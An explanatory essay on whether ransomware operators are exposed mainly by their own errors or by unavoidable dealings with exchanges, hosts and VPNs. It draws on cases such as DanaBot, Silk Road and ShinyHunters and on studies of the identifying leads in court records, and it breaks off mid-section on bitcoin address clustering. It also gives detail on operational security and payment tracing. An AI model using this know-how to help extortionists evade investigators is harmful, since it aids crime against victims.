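# Why ransomware operators get caught: human error or unavoidable contact with the outside world

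## What are the two explanations, and how can they be told apart?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or computer systems until the victim pays. Many attackers also copy data and threaten to publish it. They usually demand cryptocurrency, most often bitcoin. In recent years they have shifted from targeting individuals to targeting companies. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ranks ransomware as the most acute cyber threat to most British businesses.

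Police sometimes identify or arrest ransomware operators, or seize their money or servers. There are two common explanations for this. One is that criminals are careless, vain or tired, and sooner or later break their own security rules. The other is that nobody can extort money without using payment systems, servers and communication channels that belong to somebody else and keep records. Which explanation is right matters for where police spend their effort, and for whether they could catch an operator that is not a person. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026* (2026) reports that criminal use of AI is no longer hypothetical. An AI that made no careless mistakes would be very hard to catch if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it would run into the same trouble as anyone else who wants to be paid.

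### One operation, from access to cash-out

Suppose a criminal sets out to extort a mid-sized manufacturer. He probably did not write the ransomware himself. He is an affiliate, someone who carries out attacks with ransomware he rents from a group in return for a share of the ransom. This arrangement is known as ransomware as a service. The operator is whoever runs the extortion operation, whether a person, a group or an AI system. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Conti group, describes the group's side of the business as mostly salaried work. Its staff recruit, develop the malware, advertise it, and maintain the payment portal and the leak site, where the group names its victims and publishes their data.

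The affiliate first needs a way into the manufacturer's network. He can email staff a malicious attachment, use stolen passwords, exploit a flaw in the company's software, or buy entry from an access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the way in. Once inside, he moves from machine to machine until he controls the network. Then he copies files out, encrypts them where they are, or does both. In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022) worked from 453 Dutch police reports filed between January 2019 and July 2022. They remark that many groups said they had stolen data, but most had not.

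The attackers then leave a ransom note on the screen that tells the company where to write, either by email or on a chat page. The group runs the chat page over Tor, a network that relays traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single one of them sees both ends. The note often leaves out the price because the attackers want to look up the victim's revenue first. The company may hire a professional negotiator, who, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024), gathers information about the attack and weighs backups against payment as well as haggling. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, analysed 51 chat logs from the LockBit group and found that the negotiations repeated the same rhetorical stages, close to a script.

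If the company pays, it sends cryptocurrency to an address the attackers supply, and the group and the affiliate divide it. Either may receive the money first. Gray and colleagues report that the Conti group itself controlled payment processing, whereas *Showing the Receipts* includes receiving payments and dividing the profit in its list of the affiliate's tasks. The last stage is cash-out, which turns the ransom into ordinary money, goods or services. This generally involves an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for money, or a laundering service that first moves the coins around. Europol (2026), the EU's police agency, now describes laundering as a core service of the criminal economy.

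The operator and the affiliate also have suppliers. Some rent out servers, including "bulletproof" hosting firms that knowingly serve criminals and ignore complaints. Others distribute malware or sell anonymous connections. In *Your files have been encrypted*, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the whole sequence from 44 court documents and 10 expert interviews. They found groups that outsourced parts of the work and relied on exchanges and on mixers, services that pool many people's coins to obscure their origin.

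### Slips, contacts and exposure

Operational security, or opsec, is the set of habits and tools an operator uses to keep identity and activity apart. *Cybercrime*, a survey of the field by the criminologists Collier and Hutchings, lists anonymity networks, alternative currencies and virtual private networks (VPNs) among these tools. A VPN relays a user's traffic so that the destination site receives the VPN's address instead of the user's. A slip is an avoidable failure to follow one's own practice, so carrying out a bad plan exactly as intended doesn't count as one. For example, an operator who always connects through a VPN makes a slip by logging in from home without it one evening.

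A contact is any dealing with an outside party or system that leaves a record the operator does not control. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has come closest to mapping these contacts. Its staff found no single full picture of the path from attack to cash-out, so they made one for *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2022). The maps in *Mapping Threat Actor Behavior in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2024) put that path in the innermost circle, surrounded by the kinds of information that arise at each point along it, and then by the organizations that might have access to that information. The analysis includes hosting firms, cloud companies, antivirus vendors and exchanges. Even a company with access can hold a revealing record for years without anyone looking at it.

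Opsec tools are themselves contacts with the outside world. A VPN hides its customer from the victim's network, but the company running it may know where the customer connects from. Collier and Hutchings note that many VPN companies hand over logs when police present a warrant, and that police have even run VPNs themselves.

Exposure can mean identification, arrest, loss of funds or loss of infrastructure. These have different causes, though news reports often treat them as one. To identify someone, investigators need a link between an online name and a person. To arrest that person, they also need a police force that can reach him and is willing to do so. An exchange can freeze coins without knowing who owns them. To take down a server, police need to know where it is and have legal power there, but they don't need anyone's name.

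Operation Endgame, a police action in May 2024 against malware used to get ransomware onto computers, produced all of these in different amounts. Corder (2024), in *Massive ransomware network taken down by ‘Endgame’ international police operation*, reported four arrests, more than 100 servers taken down and over 2,000 internet domains under police control. Germany was still looking for eight other suspects. One main suspect had earned at least €69 million in cryptocurrency by renting out infrastructure to ransomware criminals. Police were watching his transactions and had legal permission to seize the money, but had not yet done so when the operation was announced.

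The gap between naming and arresting operators also distorts the public record. After the police action against LockBit, the security company Sophos observed that in earlier similar cases American prosecutors had published indictments only of people in countries unlikely to hand them over. Where an arrest is possible, prosecutors have reason to keep the indictment sealed and wait for the suspect to travel. A list of publicly named operators will therefore overrepresent those who are out of reach, which makes it a poor guide to how often identification leads to arrest. Sometimes authorities announce an identification and a shutdown together. In October 2026 Eurojust (2026), the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, announced that authorities from nine countries had shut down a group responsible for almost 1,000 attacks and had identified its main operator, who was 16.

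### The error explanation and the contact explanation

People who favor the error explanation can accept that records are everywhere. They argue that the tools for making those records useless to an investigator work well enough if the operator uses them every time, but that people don't do anything every time for years. They get bored, want credit or take shortcuts. John Fokker, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Trellix, gave a keynote on the human side of attackers at the 2025 RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting. According to ITPro's *Cyber defenders need to remember their adversaries are human* (2025), he argued that defenders are fighting real people rather than abstract threats, and that real people make mistakes. Connor Jones, a reporter for The Register, blames complacency for the arrests of highly skilled criminals who took one shortcut too many. ITPro's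 *The keys to catching a cyber crook* goes furthest, arguing that a momentary lapse is enough because a leaked internet address cannot be taken back.

Criminologists give this view some indirect support. Collier and Hutchings write that offenders who take basic precautions to hide their identities often operate with impunity, which would be less likely if contact alone were enough to expose them. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, add that criminals who deal with victims at scale generally overestimate their own opsec, as one would expect if slips were common. But they also say that simple measures protect these criminals only until the police decide to concentrate on them. A proponent of the contact explanation would say that the records needed to identify them had existed all along.

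According to the contact explanation, extortion consists of dealings with others, and each dealing leaves a record that someone else holds. The operator cannot delete that record or know what an investigator will later compare it with. Being careful reduces what each record reveals, but the records still accumulate because the operator has to keep dealing with others to keep earning.

Much of the material for this view comes from crime scripting, in which researchers break a crime into the steps and decisions it requires. Meurs and colleagues divide a ransomware attack into ten steps, from development to cash-out. *Analysing the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups* applies the method to groups that attacked organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022. Meurs and colleagues wanted to know what determines the size of a ransom,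 and Matthijsse and colleagues were looking for points where prevention could intervene. None of these studies set out to explain arrests. But a step that needs another party can create a record, so it is easy to extend the scripts into the contact explanation.

Police and prosecutors hold this view more openly. The Dutch Cybercrime Monitor describes a "criminal supply chain" behind almost every attack and calls for mandatory know-your-customer (KYC) rules in the hosting business, which would require firms to check and record who rents their servers. That proposal makes most sense if one believes that criminals will have to rent servers whatever the rules are. When Stan Duijf of the Dutch National Police announced Operation Endgame, he said, "you always leave tracks, nobody is unfindable, even online". He had good reason to say so while presenting a success, however, and eight of the people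 his colleagues had identified were still at large.

The contact explanation also has an offline version. In *Offline and Local*, the Oxford sociologists Lusthaus and Varese start from the premise that every attack stems from a person who physically exists somewhere. They visited Romania in 2014 and 2015 and interviewed 17 people, including police, a former cybercriminal and a journalist. In Râmnicu Vâlcea, a town known for online fraud, they found that many offenders knew each other personally, recruited school friends and neighbours, and used acquaintances abroad as money mules, who collect and pass on the proceeds. They studied auction fraud, which needs more people on the ground than ransomware does, so the finding applies only partly to ransomware. Local ties also didn't reliably lead to arrests. According to the University of Oxford's *Cybercriminals are not as anonymous as we think*,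 the crime was widely known about locally, and local corruption seemed to help it grow. Lusthaus and Varese mention a deputy police chief who was arrested in 2014 for passing confidential information to criminals. Neighbours could have identified many of the offenders, but for years this led to few arrests. An AI operator would have no neighbours, so the offline version could apply to it only through any people it worked with.

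### A counterfactual test

The test for telling the two explanations apart in a given case is whether the same exposure would have followed without the slip, if the contacts the extortion needed and the investigators' actions had stayed the same. If so, the contact was enough, and if not, the slip made the difference. The answer can differ between the four outcomes, so each one needs a separate test. Four invented cases illustrate this.

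The error explanation fits boasting most clearly. For example, an affiliate might be identified because he posted a photograph of a victim's locked screens on a social media account in his own name. The extortion could have gone ahead without the post, so if he had not made that mistake, there would have been no such contact and no identification from it.

An operator sells ransom bitcoin through an exchange account that he opened with his own passport. Using his passport was a mistake, but he could hardly avoid dealing with someone outside, because he had to sell the bitcoin somewhere. If he had kept his name off the account, the exchange would still have a record of the coins arriving, and investigators who traced them there could still ask it to freeze the account. He could therefore have lost the money without making the mistake, but whether he would have been identified depends on what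 else the exchange had on file. The two camps talk past each other in cases like this because one is thinking about how he was identified and the other about how he lost the money.

An operator can be exposed without breaking any of his own rules if police copy the customer database of a company that rented him a server. Something close to this happened in May 2026, when French and Dutch authorities shut down First VPN, a service for criminals, and dismantled 33 servers, as Eurojust (2026) reported. First VPN had promised to keep no user data and to refuse all cooperation with the police. The Record reported that investigators still obtained its user database and told the users that they had been identified.

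Suppose a ransomware group's developer leaves an unlocked laptop on a train, and chats on it reveal an affiliate's real name. The affiliate broke none of his own rules, and he would have stayed hidden if not for the developer's mistake. Whether this case supports the human error explanation depends on whether we are considering the group's conduct or the affiliate's. The group as a whole made an error, but for the affiliate the exposure was a risk of having partners that he could not have removed by being more careful.

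A real case that Collier and Clayton describe, involving fraud rather than ransomware, shows why each outcome needs its own answer. In 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a fake gift-voucher website, advertised it through Google, took £6,000 in a week and closed it. Customers complained and the police investigated. When they arrested him, they found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer, along with 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000, much of it since moved into cryptocurrency. The court put his total benefit at over £2.1 million, and relevant assets were seized. Collier and Clayton call the failure to encrypt such records "sadly all too common". If he had encrypted them, the police would still have investigated, because fraud needs victims and victims complain. They would also still have arrested him, because they read the files only after the arrest. But he would probably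 have lost less money, since without the records police might have known only about the £6,000.

Either explanation becomes impossible to disprove if "error" or "contact" is defined too broadly. Nearly any decision can look like a mistake after an arrest, but a choice shouldn't count as an error just because it ended badly. Customers who trusted First VPN were following their own security rules, which called for using a VPN. Similarly, "contact" is too broad if it covers every trace an operator leaves, including a boastful post that the crime didn't require.

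### Three senses of "unavoidable"

The contact explanation depends on the claim that some contacts are unavoidable, and that word has at least three meanings.

Profitable extortion logically requires only two dealings with the outside world. A demand must reach the victim, and something of value must come back. Meurs and colleagues describe a strain called eCh0raix that involves little more than this. Its users encrypt one kind of storage device and leave a note with a fixed price and a bitcoin address, with no bargaining. Even these two dealings need not leave a record. Whether a payment leaves one depends on the payment system, and *Laundering the Profits of Ransomware* (2020), based on interviews and police files, describes payment by voucher and by bitcoin as letting criminals launder "in relative anonymity" and keep the money from seizure.

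Other contacts are required in practice with today's internet and financial system. Attackers need machines to attack from and somewhere to put stolen files. An operator could in theory hold bitcoin forever and never use an exchange, but most people commit crimes for money they can spend. Collier and Hutchings note that those who take bitcoin in high-profile crimes can have difficulty turning it into cash. These contacts can change. A new payment technology might remove one, and a KYC rule can require a business that used to record almost nothing about a transaction to record the customer's passport.

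The rest are required only to make a good profit. An operator can do without affiliates, access brokers and a leak site, but would probably earn less. Conti, which went through nearly every step in the script of Meurs and colleagues, demanded larger ransoms than eCh0raix, and across their police reports the use of rented ransomware helped to explain how much attackers asked for. The reports cover only victims who went to the police, and a comparison of two strains is thin evidence, but it is plausible that operators who deal with fewer outsiders make less money. This trade-off doesn't hold at every stage. In the experience of the Dutch police, long negotiations tend to bring the ransom down, so keeping them short is both safer for the operator and more profitable.

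The weaker the sense in which contact is "unavoidable", the more room an operator has to gain safety by accepting less income. Someone content with small ransoms from a few victims could drop most of the contacts that the Conti business model involved.

### Why a slip needs a record

The two explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because a slip exposes an operator only if something records it. Logging in from home without a VPN, for example, is harmful only if the server records and keeps the IP address, and someone who can match it to a subscriber later obtains it. Likewise, a payment record or server log may contain nothing that leads to a person until the operator makes a mistake. In many cases the arrest depended on both, so there is no good way to say which one caused it.

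One way to compare the two explanations is to ask whether mistakes or outside contacts vary more between operators. Everyone who extorts money through the same channels makes roughly the same contacts, so contact is a poor explanation of why police found one operator and not another. Mistakes may explain that better. Contact is the better candidate for explaining why operators as a class keep facing exposure, however disciplined they become, especially since even a small risk at each contact adds up over a long career.

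First VPN is a rare case in which both explanations can be seen at work. At least 25 ransomware groups had used it, according to the FBI, and French police put its total number of users at up to 5,000. heise online's *Europol takes down VPN service* reports that investigators identified 506 of them. All the users had relied on the same outside service and lost its protection on the same day, yet police identified only roughly one in ten. The others may have been more careful about how they signed up and paid, the database may have held less about them, or investigators may not have got to them yet.

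## What do the cases of carelessness, vanity and fatigue show?

People blame "human error" both when an operator forgets to switch on his VPN and when he never understood how police could trace him, though the two failures have little in common. The psychologist James Reason drew the usual distinctions in *Human Error* (1990). A slip, such as pasting the wrong text into a chat, is an action that doesn't go as intended, usually because the person's attention wandered. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting the VPN. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a bad plan. Reason treated violations, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule, as a separate class.

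The error explanation needs a broader sense of "slip" than Reason's, one that covers his slips, lapses and violations but not his mistakes. An operator who slips in this sense could have stayed hidden by doing what he does on other days, whereas one who makes a mistake would have had to learn something first. Several of the best-known cases are at least partly mistakes.

Most of these cases also involve crimes closely related to ransomware, not ransomware itself: a malware rental business, a drug market, and a group that mostly extorts companies over stolen data.

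### Malware developers who infected themselves

DanaBot is malware that copies passwords and other login data from infected computers and uploads them to a server. Its developers began selling it on Russian cybercrime forums in 2018, charging affiliates $3,000 to $4,000 a month for access. In May 2025 the US government unsealed charges against 16 people whom it accuses of running and selling it, and put the damage at more than 300,000 infected systems and $50 million in losses. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that, according to the FBI, many of the defendants exposed their identities by infecting their own computers.

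DanaBot's operators infected their own computers with the malware, which uploaded their credentials to the servers that held their victims' credentials. The FBI seized those servers in 2022. In the criminal complaint, investigators wrote that some of the infections looked deliberate, as a way to test the malware, and that others seemed inadvertent.

The seizure of DanaBot's servers did not depend on the self-infections, because investigators found the evidence of them on servers they had already taken. Error better explains how the defendants were identified. According to the FBI, self-infection exposed many of them. A defendant who had never infected his own PC would not have left his passwords among the stolen data, and the FBI would have needed another way to connect his online name to him. It might have found one through the payments, since affiliates paid every month and PayPal was among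 the companies that the government thanked for their help.

The accidental infections are clearly slips. The deliberate ones are harder to classify, but Reason would call them mistakes, because a developer who tests malware on a computer that also holds his personal logins is carrying out a bad plan. In both cases, the data became evidence only when the FBI took the server, much as LockBit's internal records did after police broke into the group's systems.

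Charging suspects does not guarantee their arrest. Prosecutors obtained the indictment in September 2022 and kept it sealed for more than two and a half years. The two alleged ringleaders are from Novosibirsk in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens.

### Early mistakes that later caution cannot undo

Silk Road was a drug market that ran as a hidden site on Tor from 2011 to 2013. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. Shortly after his arrest, a security writer known as the grugq used the criminal complaint to list his mistakes in *It Was DPR, in the Tor HS, With the BTC*. The grugq dated the most serious ones to the first ten months of 2011, when the market was new, and concluded that Ulbricht's security improved as the business grew, but too late.

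The complaint describes two chains of evidence. The first begins with a user called "altoid", who advertised Silk Road on two forums, one of them for bitcoin enthusiasts. Altoid stayed on the bitcoin forum, argued about economics, asked about programming, and after ten months posted a Gmail address that contained Ulbricht's full name. The second chain connects Ulbricht to the Silk Road server. Investigators linked him to the name "frosty" on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other questions, and the key that an administrator used to log in to the server carried the same name. Silk Road's code also contained the address of a VPN server, and somebody had connected to that VPN server from about 500 feet away from where somebody had opened Ulbricht's Gmail.

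Silk Road needed customers, so somebody had to advertise it, and that contact was unavoidable in practice. But Ulbricht did not have to advertise under a name that he then used to make friends, or post his own Gmail address under it. Still, it is not clear that he would have escaped without the Gmail post, since the login key and the VPN server would have remained as evidence. The grugq thought the separation between Ulbricht's identities was so weak that any error would have exposed him. When several errors could each have led to the same result, removing one changes nothing, so the counterfactual test has to remove them all together. Another reason for caution is that a complaint is the investigators' own account, and investigators sometimes conceal where a lead came from.

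These errors are hard to call slips, because in early 2011 Ulbricht had hardly any security practice to depart from. Using one name for business and company was a mistake in Reason's sense. The Gmail post ten months later may have been a lapse, if he had forgotten what else he had posted as altoid. The difference affects when an operator is most at risk. Lapses can happen at any point in a career, while mistakes of inexperience cluster at the beginning, when an operator has little to protect and so little reason to be careful. A forum may keep the evidence of those mistakes for years, so even an operator who becomes very disciplined can still depend on nobody looking up what he wrote as a beginner.

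### Two kinds of boasting

A changing group of people has used the name ShinyHunters for data theft and extortion since 2019. The early members lived mainly in France, and police there and elsewhere arrested them one at a time. In 2025 ShinyHunters became part of a larger alliance, Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters. The alliance's members telephoned employees of large companies and persuaded them to connect a malicious app to their firm's Salesforce account, where companies keep customer data. They then threatened to publish data from three dozen firms.

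One of the three administrators of the alliance's Telegram channel called himself Rey. He had run the leak site of the ransomware group Hellcat and was now releasing a ransomware service for the alliance. In November 2025 Krebs on Security (2025) identified him as a 15-year-old in Amman, Jordan, and explained how it had traced him.

In February 2024 Rey, using an older name, offered stolen data on a crime forum and gave a Telegram account as his contact. That May he used the same account to post a screenshot in a group chat of a scam email he found funny. It was a common type, in which the sender claims to have filmed the recipient through his webcam and quotes one of his real passwords as proof. Rey had blacked out the first half of his email address but left the password readable. The password was unusual and 15 characters long, and a company that indexes stolen credentials had seen it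 with only one email address.

The company had that address because somebody else's password-stealing malware had infected the family PC Rey used. The stolen data included the family's surname, their address in Amman, and signs that the father worked for an airline. In another Telegram channel, Rey had said that his father was a pilot and that he had Irish ancestors, and had posted a graphic about one Irish surname. The PC's stored form data listed that surname as his paternal grandmother's maiden name. Krebs emailed the father, who thought the message was a scam and forwarded it to his son. The son then replied to Krebs.

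The only step in this chain that extortion required was giving customers a way to reach him. Without the screenshot, Krebs would have had no password to search for, and knowing that Rey was a pilot's son with Irish relatives would have been a weak lead by itself. Krebs's identification of Rey therefore depended on talk that Rey could have kept to himself. But Rey also told Krebs that European police had already contacted him, and that he had been cooperating with police since at least June 2025. Krebs could not verify the cooperation. If police did reach Rey first, they may have found him without the screenshot.

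The role of vanity is also debatable, since Rey was joking with people he regarded as friends. The grugq similarly reads Ulbricht's forum posts as a search for social validation. Rey also took the precaution of hiding the part of the image that he thought would identify him. He was wrong about which part would, so his error was again more a mistake than a slip.

A different kind of boasting followed ShinyHunters' break-in at the FBI's recruitment website in September 2026. The group bragged about having stolen data on FBI personnel and job applicants, Lynch reported in *Dutch National Police arrest member of group that claimed to have hacked FBI*, and threatened to publish the files, which reportedly included medical records and home addresses. The FBI then moved with "uncommon speed" against anyone who had been in touch with Rey or the other suspects, according to Krebs (2026) in *Feds Suspect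 Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site*. Jordanian authorities detained Rey in early October, and US officials cited by Kitson (2026) in *Manhunt continues for ShinyHunters as new arrest made in Jordan* said he is cooperating with the FBI. On 9 October Krebs reported that the FBI had arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive who negotiated with extortionists on behalf of victims. Prosecutors have charged him with extortion offences. These are allegations, and some of the details come from unnamed sources.

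The gang's taunting of the FBI cannot have caused the arrest of Pepijn van der Stap, a 23-year-old Dutchman with an earlier conviction. Dutch police arrested him on the evening of 15 September, and Krebs on Security dates the theft from the FBI to the days after that. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI arrests another hacker connected to ShinyHunters, Patel says* counts three publicly announced arrests since news of the breach broke and mentions his, which can make his arrest look like a response to the taunt. If anything, the arrest helped bring about the taunt, since Krebs writes that it allowed Rey to take control of the group.

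The Dutch arrest also gave investigators new evidence. A source told Krebs that police caught the suspect while he was using his account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and could read his recent conversations, including some with negotiators in Canada and the United States. Some of the October arrests might therefore have happened without any taunt. The FBI's motivation and its evidence both changed within a fortnight, and nobody outside the investigation can say which mattered more.

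The taunt cannot explain how Rey was identified, because his name had been public for ten months, but it may well explain why he was in custody by October. Some boasts give investigators information, while a taunt like this only gives them a reason to try harder, which helps only if there are records to find. A taunt that leads to an arrest is therefore weaker evidence for the human-error explanation than it looks.

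Some of the publicity extortionists seek is also useful to their business and not necessarily a sign of vanity, because threats work better when victims have heard of the people making them. From May to October 2026, ShinyHunters had a public website that listed nearly 100 victims and urged them to negotiate. By the FBI's count, the group extorted more than $70 million that year. Choosing the FBI as a target, however, was probably a bad business decision.

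### Fatigue, and what security costs

The closest research, *Cybercrime is (often) boring* by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, does not suggest that fatigue makes criminals careless. It covers the people who keep criminal services running. It draws on eleven interviews with people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites and online gamers offline for a fee, and on searches of an archive of more than 70 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels.

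Running cybercrime services is something like a dull office job. Providers rent servers, get banned by hosting companies, rent others, answer complaints and scan for machines to use in attacks. Forum moderators read hundreds of posts, often for around $20 a month. The work earns little respect from other hackers, and people notice it only when something breaks. Some like it at first because it's easy. One provider said he could sit in his chair, smoke weed and still make money. Another lost all motivation after almost a year and left.

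In this study, boredom mainly led people to quit. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system. The study did not measure whether bored administrators made more security errors, and no other study seems to have done so. Boredom could even reduce such errors, because if the most fed-up people quit, those who stay may be the ones who can stand routine.

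Still, the study gives the error explanation some support. Collier and colleagues describe the administrators' defences against police as folk wisdom, rules of thumb that they share without much idea of why they work. People who rely on such rules will make mistakes when circumstances change, however alert they are. The researchers also suggest that police should deliberately make the work more boring, since each website they take down forces somebody to set everything up again. Ransomware involves similar chores, such as the customer support that persuades victims it is worth paying, but the interviews were with booter providers, whose business is smaller and pays less. A salaried ransomware developer might put up with more boredom.

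Erik van de Sandt, a specialist in the high-tech crime unit of the Dutch National Police, studied more disciplined offenders for his doctoral thesis, *The Technical Computer Security Practices of Cyber Criminals* (2019). He used public and confidential material about some of the world's most serious organized cybercriminals, and treated them as people with security needs of their own. In an interview for The Record's *How law enforcement can stay a step ahead of hackers*, he described an underground economy that sells security products to criminals, and said that groups spread their assets over several countries, use deception and even spy on their own partners. He thinks these measures work, because more complex security makes investigations longer and more complex. In the thesis he calls criminals' security a prime cause of a crisis in police effectiveness.

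Van de Sandt explains these practices partly through economics. Checking a new partner takes time, and the partner may take his business to someone less suspicious. An operator who refuses to deal with strangers has fewer customers. Those who skip a precaution for such reasons do so knowingly, so these are violations in Reason's sense rather than carelessness. Precautions can also affect an operator's personal life. The grugq argues that strict security isolated Ulbricht, who rented a room under a false name and spent his social life on the Silk Road forums among customers, dealers and undercover police. That is a psychological reading of a court document, but it suggests that strict security can create a need to talk, which then undermines that security.

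Van de Sandt's favourite examples of error involve other people. One is the criminal who can't tell his girlfriend what he does, and so gives her rules about the computer that she has no reason to obey. Another is the brilliant scheme that fails because a partner is less enthusiastic about it. In both, the person who designed the security measures followed them. Van de Sandt also says that every criminal method has weaknesses, some of them unavoidable, so he partly agrees with those who blame unavoidable contact with the outside world.

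### Does hindsight create the errors?

Everyone who has judged these cases already knew how they ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The grugq, for example, lists among Ulbricht's failures that both Ulbricht and Dread Pirate Roberts admired the Austrian School of economics. Many other people on bitcoin forums in 2011 admired it too, and nobody would have called this a security failure if Ulbricht had never been caught.

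A partial reply is to judge each act by what the operator was trying to do at the time. Rey blacked out half of his email address, so he clearly wanted to keep it secret, and he failed. His failure is evident even without knowing about the arrest in Jordan. The DanaBot developers can't have meant to put their own passwords in a store of stolen ones, at least in the accidental cases. Ulbricht's taste in economists fails this test and should come off the list. However, this test can't show how much a given error raises the risk of getting caught. Plenty of operators have presumably posted careless screenshots and remained free, but nobody investigated them, so they can't be used for comparison.

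### Is error itself unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some systems are bound to have accidents. These systems have many parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Small faults are always present, and sooner or later some combine.

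Rey's exposure fits this description well. A readable password, an infected family computer and a remark about an Irish surname were each nearly harmless, but together they identified a household. Perrow also warned that adding safety devices makes a system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. This is similar to van de Sandt's point about brilliant schemes that nobody could carry out.

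If the chance of a revealing error on any working day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, that is about 63% after a thousand days and 95% after three thousand. An operator who could have avoided any single error is therefore unlikely to avoid them all over a long career. On this view, fallibility is as much a fixed condition of crime as the need to get paid, so the explanations of human error and unavoidable outside contact become harder to separate.

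The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to. Both numbers vary between operators, since some are ten times as careful as others and anyone can retire early, as the bored booter providers did. An error also has to leave a record that somebody examines before it can lead to an arrest. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen tallied arrests connected with darknet markets, the successors of Silk Road. Motherboard reported that he knew of around 70 markets and only four arrested operators, and believed he had found nearly all such arrests. The people who ran the other markets must have made errors too. Some of those markets were short-lived, and later arrests may have changed the ratio, but the tally is hard to reconcile with the idea that error soon leads to arrest.

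If p fell to zero, the risk in Perrow's argument and in the formula would also fall to zero, but any risk that comes from paying and being paid would stay the same. Human operators never get p to zero, so their cases can't show how large the remaining risk would be.

### Has anyone counted?

Individual cases reach the news partly because they are funny, and a developer who infects himself makes a better story than one whom police found through a hosting bill. A dataset that recorded how police first identified each offender would help. Branwen's tally of about 312 arrests categorizes them by the person's role, market, country and product, but not by what led police to the person. Hutchings's *Cambridge Computer Crime Database* collects arrests, charges and prosecutions for computer crime in the United Kingdom since 2010. It is useful for counting cases, which is different from sorting them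 by cause.

The best available count is by Tippe and Tippe (2024), in *Onion Services in the Wild*. They searched the US Justice Department's press releases for crimes that involved hidden sites on Tor, obtained the court documents, and ended up with 136 usable cases filed between 2011 and 2023. For each they looked for the identifying lead, the piece of evidence that first connected a defendant to the crime. The most common leads were these, with two groups of defendants shown separately:

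| Identifying lead | All cases (136) | Drug sellers (63) | Site operators (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical surveillance | 19.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Police malware | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Co-conspirator | 10.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Misconfigured server | 5.9% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Metadata | 5.1% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Cryptocurrency tracing | 4.4% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Undercover agent or informant | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0% |

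Tippe and Tippe conclude that user mistakes are investigators' main source of leads, but their figures only partly support this. The leads that look most like errors, which are misconfigured servers and the linking of pseudonyms, metadata and other scraps of information, account for about 23% of cases. Surveillance, co-conspirators, undercover work and cryptocurrency tracing, which mostly exploit dealings that the crime required, account for 39%. The comparison depends on how police malware, which investigators planted on websites to unmask visitors, is classified, since counting it with the errors raises their share to about 37%.

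Drug sellers have to post parcels, and police found over a third of them by watching people in the physical world. Site operators don't post anything, and in nine of their 16 cases the lead was a misconfigured server or metadata. The error explanation therefore fits people who run criminal services online much better than it fits drug sellers. A ransomware group with a leak site is more like a site operator than a drug seller, although it also has affiliates and ransoms to handle.

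Sixteen is a small number, and the sample contains only people whom American prosecutors caught and chose to announce. Prosecutors had also sealed or redacted many of the documents, especially in large operations. Only three of the 136 cases fall under hacking, the category that includes ransomware infrastructure. Together, those three produced four kinds of lead, including cryptocurrency tracing. No public dataset appears to sort ransomware operators by what exposed them.

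## What does getting paid reveal?

Cryptocurrency tracing supplied the first lead in only 4.4% of the cases that Tippe and Tippe counted. Every bitcoin payment is recorded on a permanent public list called the blockchain, but the list contains no names. It shows only that one address, a string of letters and digits, sent a certain amount to another at a certain time, and anyone can create an address without giving a name. To get from a ransom to a person, investigators have to work out which addresses share an owner and then find a company that knows who one of the owners is.

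### How a payment becomes a lead

Suppose a manufacturer pays a ransom of 6 bitcoin to address A, which the attackers provided, and then reports the attack to the police. Two weeks later, a single transaction spends those 6 bitcoin together with 4 bitcoin from address B. It sends 9.5 bitcoin to address C and 0.499 to address D, and the remaining 0.001 is the transaction fee.

To spend the coins at an address, the owner needs its private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. This transaction needed the keys to both A and B, so one person or group probably holds both. This inference is the most common form of address clustering, which means using transaction patterns to infer that several addresses have one owner. An operator who wants to move 9.5 bitcoin but doesn't have that much at any single address has to combine several. Clustering can also link addresses indirectly. If the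 owner of B spent coins from B and another address, E, together last year, then A, B and E belong in one cluster, even though A and E have never appeared in the same transaction.

The 0.499 bitcoin at D are probably change. Bitcoin software usually sends whatever is left over to a new address that also belongs to the sender. This inference is weaker because an outsider can't always tell the payment from the change.

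The police now look for B in old reports and find it in a ransom note that a dental clinic received 18 months earlier. The two attacks may have used different malware and different names, but the same person or group seems to have received the money. Investigators can now search the clinic's server logs and emails for mistakes the attackers made when they had less experience.

Address C belongs to an exchange. Blockchain analysis companies keep lists of such addresses, which they compile partly by making small deposits and watching where the coins go. If the exchange follows KYC rules, it knows which customer it assigned C to. With the right legal order, the police can get that customer's identity documents, login records and bank details. They can also ask the exchange to freeze whatever is left in the account.

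The identity documents at the end of the payment trail may belong to a money mule, or to somebody whose passport scan the operator bought. The police then have a person to question but have not yet identified the operator.

### Where clustering fails

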